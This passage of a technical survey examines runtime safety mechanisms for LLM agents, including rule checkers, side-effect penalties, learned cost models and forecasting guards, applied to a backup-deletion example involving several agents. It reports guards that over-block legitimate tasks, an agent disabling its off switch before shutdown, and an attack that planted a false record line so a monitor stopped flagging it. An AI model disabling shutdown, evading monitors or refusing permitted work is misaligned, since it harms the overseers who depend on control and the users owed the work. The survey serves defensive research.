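The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but they also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks that the prompt blocked fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, but its agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks.

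*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call while the model is generating it, and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. On simulated retail and airline service, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The system never lets through a call that breaks a written rule, so the 100% follows from the design and doesn't show that the written rules are the right ones. The change in the share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative. It rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

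The rules of Kamath and colleagues can also query the systems an agent works on. Before a refund, for example, their checker looks up how the customer originally paid. Before B deletes a volume, a similar rule could check whether the volume has a usable copy. That would catch the hazard even though A does not appear in B's own history.

Neither test involved a delay of weeks or a hazard left by another agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules that are closer to the backup example and applied them to recorded runs. Each rule requires approval before a risky action, and one covers disabling a protection. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks whose individual steps look harmless, and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that read malicious text. They also flagged 29.3% of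 AgentDojo's harmless runs, which is too many for a shield that blocks whatever it flags.

These figures are weak evidence about temporal rules, because the recordings leave out most of the information such rules need. AgentDojo gives the user no chance to approve anything after the first message, so the rules flagged every risky type of action. It also has no tools for disabling protections, so the rule most relevant to A never applied there. None of the benchmarks recorded when each action happened, so Kekatos and colleagues could demonstrate rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves. In those logs, exporting data was acceptable 12 hours after the user's consent but a violation after 48 hours.

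### Penalties for side effects

A rule covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. A more general approach is to penalize an agent for changing its environment more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a *baseline*, the state used for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

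Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access to other states:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. In the undiscounted version, $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability with which any policy could eventually reach state $y$ from state $x$. Breaking a vase increases the penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

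Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities in terms of goals instead of states. Their *attainable utility* penalty is, before scaling,

$$\sum_i \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $Q_{R_i}$ is the best return the agent could then achieve on an auxiliary goal $R_i$. The goals can be random. In one small grid, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner it could not get it out of.

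The baseline that a safety rule compares the world with can give an agent unwanted incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes by others, such as a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt. Using a world in which the agent never acted avoids this, but can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Likewise, an agent rewarded for restoring a backup might switch it off again.

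The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes both incentives by comparing the outcome only with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. When the vase later falls, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent receives no penalty.

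In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent disables its off switch two steps before a scheduled shutdown. Comparing this action with doing nothing at that step shows little difference, because an agent that did nothing would still have one more chance to disable the switch. At their usual discount factor of 0.996, this immediate comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The version of their agent that used only the immediate comparison failed this test.

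### When a penalty detects A's hazard

To catch delayed effects, both groups add two simulations of the future, one starting from the state after the action and the other from the state after doing nothing. Both simulations assume that the agent does nothing further. Whether this detects A's hazard depends on how long the simulations run and whether they include B.

Suppose B deletes the volume 200 steps later with a probability of 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, consider only whether the company can still get its data, which counts as 1 if it can and 0 if it cannot. The penalty for switching off the backup is then:

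| Where the two simulations are compared | Penalty for A |
|---|---|
| Immediately after A's action | 0 |
| At step 9 | 0 |
| At all later steps, with B left out | 0 |
| At all later steps, with B included and a discount factor of 0.99 | 0.013 |
| At one step after B's deletion | 0.1 |

Turner and colleagues simulated only to step 9. That was reasonable for episodes of at most 20 steps, but it would miss B. Krakovna and colleagues compare all later steps but discount them, so the penalty shrinks as the delay grows. Comparing a single late step avoids the discount, but the designer has to choose a step after the harm. All three approaches give a penalty of zero if the simulation contains no deletions or disk faults.

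B's penalty is 1 because its deletion immediately destroys the only copy, provided that B's model represents the fact that the backup is missing. C's penalty is always zero, because C did nothing and doing nothing is the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues recognized this weakness and gave the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Answering its alerts would be a better baseline for C, but then somebody has to specify C's duty, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

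The experiments used small grids and a perfect simulator of what happens when the agent does nothing. Computing reachability between all pairs of states would be impossible on a real server. Later work has improved other parts of the approach. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is in use and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Any such adjustment depends on seeing the outcomes, but the loss of a database would happen weeks after A's decision.

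### When the real goal becomes clear later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a theoretical reason for keeping options open. In their *delayed-specification assistance game*, an agent begins with only a range of possible goals. A human reveals the true goal at some later time, and the agent can learn nothing more about it before then. If the chance of this happening is $p$ at each step, the agent should choose its early actions to maximize

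$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)],$$

summed over time with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The first term is the average immediate reward over the possible goals. The second is how well the agent could do from its current state once it knew the true one.

A's instructions mentioned only disk space, but an agent that considered recovering old data a possible goal would have some reason to keep the backup. That reason may be weak if A can be corrected later. If $p$ is 1% per step and B deletes the volume after 200 steps, there is an 87% chance that the company states its real goal in time for A to switch the backup on again. This assumes that A is still available to be corrected, as the agent in the game always is. In a persistent environment, A has often finished by then, so its actions should leave the server safe without any later correction.

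The paper shows that the side-effect penalty's weight corresponds to $p/(1-p)$, and concludes that agents should be more cautious when they expect correction later. But this ratio falls as $p$ falls, so it does not support that conclusion. In tests with correction after ten steps, an agent with an attainable utility penalty outperformed an ordinary agent on 78% of 1,000 random goals in one grid, but on only 49% in another.

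### Rules that are too strict

The deletion rule forbids B to delete anything, even temporary files, while the backup is off. If the disk is full and the backup needs the space those files occupy to run again, A cannot satisfy the restoration rule while B obeys the deletion rule. ContrAgent checks whether a set of rules can all hold together, but it would find no conflict here, since both rules hold if nobody ever switches off a backup. The conflict appears only in a model that includes disk space.

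A narrower rule would forbid deleting the only usable copy of any data. Kekatos and colleagues found that this kind of precision reduced false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against any unapproved transfer flagged 44% of harmless runs and detected 79% of successful attacks. When the rule covered only payees who did not appear in earlier account records, it flagged 24% of harmless runs and detected 70% of successful attacks.

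Counting all violations equally can also mislead. In another test by Xiao and colleagues, Claude 3.7 completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Most of the violations were of one rule, which barred writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts with no violations rose to between 19% and 59%, depending on the type of task.

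### Hazards nobody listed and states nobody checked

ContrAgent's rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs on SOPBench. Correcting any errors in the most important fact it checked would have raised this only to 75.4%, so nearly all the missed runs broke requirements for which there was no rule. These gaps remained even though SOPBench's customer-service procedures were written down in full, which most companies' server procedures are not. Side-effect penalties may catch some hazards that no rule covers, but only those whose consequences appear in the simulation.

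Even a good rule fails if the shield cannot observe the relevant state. B's delete command looks the same whether or not a backup exists. Low and Kumar point out that a cost based only on the current state and action cannot work when the state leaves out something important, so they give the agent a summary of its history. That would help an agent that had forgotten its own earlier action, but B's history does not include A's actions. The shield has to find out from the server whether a backup exists.

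The rule also has to get its information from a reliable source. Kekatos and colleagues planted one false line in runs that their payee rule, or a similar rule about email recipients, had flagged. In 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the email runs, the line made the attacker look like a known contact, and the rule no longer flagged the run. The attack stopped working when the rule accepted only answers to lookups that the agent had made, though an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still succeed. For B, a note that backups are running should therefore count as weak evidence. A recent test that restored the data from a copy is much stronger evidence, and such a test would also have exposed GitLab's failing backups.

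## Can a hazard be recognised before it is triggered?

When no rule covers a hazard, the warning has to come from a model that has learned to recognise hazards. Some researchers train such a model on judgements of finished runs. Others have a language model forecast how an unfinished run will continue and then judge the next action based on that forecast.

### Learning from verdicts on whole runs

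A person watching a run can often tell whether it was acceptable without being able to state the rule. Low and Kumar (2024) trained a network on runs labelled only as safe or unsafe. The network gives each step a score, and the scores add up to the logarithm of the predicted chance that the run was safe, so one very low score is enough to mark the whole run as unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show an evaluator the whole run and then ask for a judgment on each segment. Their method, RLSF, treats these judgments as noisy labels because an unsafe segment can contain harmless steps.

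RLSF needs to know in advance how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, remove that requirement. Their model estimates the chance $p_t$ that a run has not yet broken the unknown rule by step $t$, and splits it into one factor per step:

$$p_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_t, \qquad f_t = \frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Every factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a low factor marks a step where the estimate dropped sharply. Suppose the estimate for a short version of the backup example runs 0.98, 0.60, 0.59, 0.10:

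| Step | Chance of no violation so far | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lists the largest files | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A switches off the backup | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| A checks the free space | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| B deletes the volume | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.77 |

The cost in the last column is $-\ln f_t$. The four costs add up to 2.30, which is $-\ln 0.10$, so the method spreads one verdict over the whole run, much as RUDDER spreads a late reward. An ordinary constrained decision process can then limit the expected total cost. If at least 90% of runs must be acceptable, the limit is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11.

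Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with simulated robots, such as running as fast as possible under a speed limit. A program counted the unsafe steps in each run and labelled the run unacceptable if there were more than 25. TraCeS did not have access to the count or the 25-step limit, yet it kept the average count below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler method with the same information did so on only five. RLSF, which knew the limit, did so on seven of the eight tasks it could run, but TraCeS earned more reward on six of those eight. Because these are averages, individual runs may still have exceeded the limit.

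In these tests, the program labelled each selected run every 5 or 20 steps, so its verdicts did not arrive very late. When it gave only one verdict at the end, the average count exceeded 25 on two of four tasks and reached 51 on one of them. This single-verdict version is the closest to the situation of a company that learns of a loss weeks later.

### Why a verdict on harm misses the hazard

A drop at A's step, as in the table, would warn the company early, but a well-trained model would not produce one if the verdict is whether the company lost its data. In many runs A switches off the backup and nobody deletes anything. Those runs are acceptable, so every factor in them should be close to 1, including the factor for A's step. The model calculates that factor from the run up to that point, so A's step must get the same factor in runs that later end in a loss. Nearly all of the drop then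 falls on B's deletion, which is too late to warn the company.

Low and colleagues assume in TraCeS that no later action can undo a violation. This is true of lost data but not of a missing backup, because C could have switched the backup job on again. Labels that record whether harm occurred are therefore a poor substitute for labels that record whether a hazard is present. If inspectors instead checked whether each live database has a usable copy, the estimate of safety should fall when the old copies expire and rise again if C restores the job. The estimate cannot rise in TraCeS because it is a product of factors that cannot exceed 1.

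The company could avoid this problem by labelling something that nobody can undo, such as a database having gone a full day without a usable copy. The model could then learn to penalize A's step, though it would give C no credit for a late repair. The Harm Score for agents' stored files also grades a dangerous state directly, even if no damage has occurred yet.

The factors also show which steps predict a violation, but those steps may not have caused it. In the robot tasks, the estimated cost typically peaked near the step where the count crossed the limit, although that step was no worse than the costly steps before it. Suppose the model sees B's commands but not whether a backup exists, and B tries to restore the data after deleting the volume. Runs in which the restoration succeeds are acceptable, so the deletion itself gets a factor near 1. A failed restoration gets a factor near 0,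 although it did no harm. An investigator who treated the estimated costs as degrees of responsibility would therefore blame the failed restoration.

### What LPS-Bench tests

Forecasting methods are meant to give a warning during the run. *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the main tests for them, and checks whether agents plan safely through long tasks. It has 570 cases based on 65 scenarios in seven areas, including web browsing, office work and operating systems.

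The cases cover nine kinds of risk. Four arise from ordinary requests, when an agent overlooks a dependency between subtasks, follows instructions too literally, makes a false assumption or plans wastefully. The other five involve a hostile user, who may, for example, split a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts. In one case involving an ordinary request, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads" and mentions office credentials, but there are several accounts and no list of names. A safe agent asks for clarification before booking.

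Language models wrote the requests, simulated tools and safety criteria in LPS-Bench, and people reviewed them. Another language model checks the complete record of each run against that case's criteria, which can catch an unsafe step even if the run ends well. Some failures only waste time or money, so the failure rate is higher than the rate of serious damage. The overlooked dependency is the closest match to the backup example, although in LPS-Bench the dependency lies within one agent's task.

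### Forecasting the rest of the run

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a guard that checks an agent before each action. The guard works in two stages:

1. It reads the user's request and the run so far, and writes a short account of what the agent will probably do next.
2. It reads that account together with the run so far, and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the label "unsafe" stops the agent.

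One model does both jobs. During training, it writes eight forecasts for each unfinished run and makes eight judgments from each forecast. A forecast $S$ earns the reward

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{Sim}(S,s) + \lambda u,$$

where $\text{Sim}(S,s)$ measures how well it agrees with a summary $s$ of what really happened next, and $u$ is the average reward of the judgments based on it, which depends mostly on whether they were correct. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a forecast has to be both accurate and useful for the judgment.

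On LPS-Bench, harmful outcomes fell from 84% without a guard to 7.5% with JANUS:

| Guard | Cases with a harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model JANUS starts from | 32.3% |
| JANUS trained without forecasting | 21.1% |
| JANUS with forecasts turned off during use | 16.3% |
| JANUS | 7.5% |
| JANUS given a summary of the real continuation | 5.3% |

Forecasting therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but even an untrained guard prevents most of the failures. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

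The training data are a larger concern. Language models simulated the agents and the tools, and GPT-5.5 labelled all 75,180 examples. The guard may have learned to judge danger as GPT-5.5 does and to miss the same hazards. The training runs also resemble LPS-Bench, since the risks they attribute to agents include the same four kinds of failure that the benchmark attributes to ordinary requests. This may help explain why JANUS had its largest advantage there.

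The guard's warnings also tended to come late. When it had only the first quarter of a run, harmful outcomes rose to 49.8%, compared with 33.2% for a competing guard under the same restriction. When it had the first half, the rate fell to 27.9%. Much of the guard's success therefore depends on evidence that appears close to the harm, whereas A acts at the beginning.

### Checking forecasts against written policies

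*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to a written rule. Before an agent acts on a computer, a language model predicts the action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, then compares both predictions with a set of written policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. In the motivating example, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running, which breaks other programs that rely on the old version. A policy against damaging the system could cover this without mentioning Python, so forecasting lets a general rule apply to hazards its author did not foresee.

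SafePred raised compliance with the policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of agents that operate a desktop computer. Most of that gain came from immediate risks. On tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%, but these percentages imply only 44 such tasks and a difference of three runs. A general safety prompt also reached 100% on these tasks, although its agent completed only one. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on them as 35%, which is impossible with 44 tasks and matches its overall rate. The paper's other figures imply 25%, barely above the 23% without a guard.

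### False alarms

The number of useful tasks a guard interrupts matters as much as the harm it prevents, because a guard that stopped every agent immediately would get a perfect safety score. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on useful tasks only on AgentDojo, where agents completed 68% of 97 ordinary tasks both with and without JANUS. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.75 more than halved the average rate of harmful outcomes across three benchmarks, but agents then completed only 46% of the ordinary tasks.

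SafePred flagged 4.5% of safe actions on recorded web tasks. If errors are independent, a task of 20 safe actions has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. When hazards are rare, a larger share of warnings are false. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a month and five of them create a latent hazard. A guard that catches 90% of those five and flags 4.5% of the rest would produce about 450 false warnings and four or five correct ones. Its *recall*, the share of hazards it catches, would be 90%, and its *precision*, the share of warnings that are correct, would be about 1%.

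*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts with four language models as agents. When a forecast could block an action, all four models followed the safety rules more closely on office-style tasks, but three completed less of the work. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful fell for three of the four. With the checks, the models also processed about six times as much text on office tasks and three times as much on household tasks. When the forecast was only advice, two of the four followed the office rules less closely than with no forecast at all.

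Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts given to one agent. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the risk judgments that decided what to block, the agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the judgments, the safety score was 90 out of 100, higher than with genuine forecasts, but task completion fell to 14. A rise in safety alone is therefore poor evidence that a guard's forecasts are accurate.

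### When another agent will supply the trigger

JANUS forecasts how the current run will continue. A goes on to check the free space and report that the task is complete, so even a perfect forecast of its run would contain no harm. Trying out A's command on a copy of the server would not help either, since the copy would just have more free space. Zhao and colleagues also found that forecasts often missed more of the risky actions when they extended beyond the next step. The longest forecasts covered six actions, far fewer than the number between A's action and B's.

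A hazard is easier to recognise when an agent is about to trigger it than when it is first created. In *JANUS*'s main example, an agent has set up a program that needs a particular graphics driver, and later plans to install a newer driver that would break it. The guard can make the connection because both jobs are in the same record. If one agent had created the hazard and another were about to trigger it, a guard watching the second agent would also need the first agent's record, or would have to check the server. Even if one agent had done both jobs, a guard might miss the connection because its view of the history can be limited. *JANUS* trained its guard on at most 6,000 characters of history, and *SafePred*'s model received only the last seven steps.

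In A's case, the guard would do better to forecast what could happen to the server than which commands A will run next. It could check which failures, such as a failed disk or a deleted volume, the company could no longer recover from after the change. Like the overseer in MONA, it would not have to predict B's task. None of these experiments tested such a guard on a hazard triggered by another agent's later task.

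### What an overseer should do with a warning

The right response to a warning depends on how much is lost if the alarm is false. Suppose the guard has a precision of 1%, and an unrepaired hazard has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. Acting on a warning then prevents an expected loss of only 0.1. Cancelling A's task is not worthwhile, because it gives up a gain of 1. An automatic check for a usable copy is worthwhile, because it uses resources worth only 0.01. If the check finds no copy, the overseer can restore the job or ask A to free space another way.

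A warning about an irreversible action such as B's deletion should hold the action until someone has confirmed that another copy exists.

The overseer should also keep a warning open until somebody has inspected the server, even if A has finished its task. Sending C 450 false warnings a month would make C more likely to ignore the correct one, so software should check each warning first and pass on only confirmed hazards. An agent should not treat the absence of a warning as permission. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

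Each inspection also shows whether a hazard was present, which is the label TraCeS lacks in the backup example. The company should inspect some unflagged servers at random, because inspecting only flagged ones would not reveal the hazards the guard misses.
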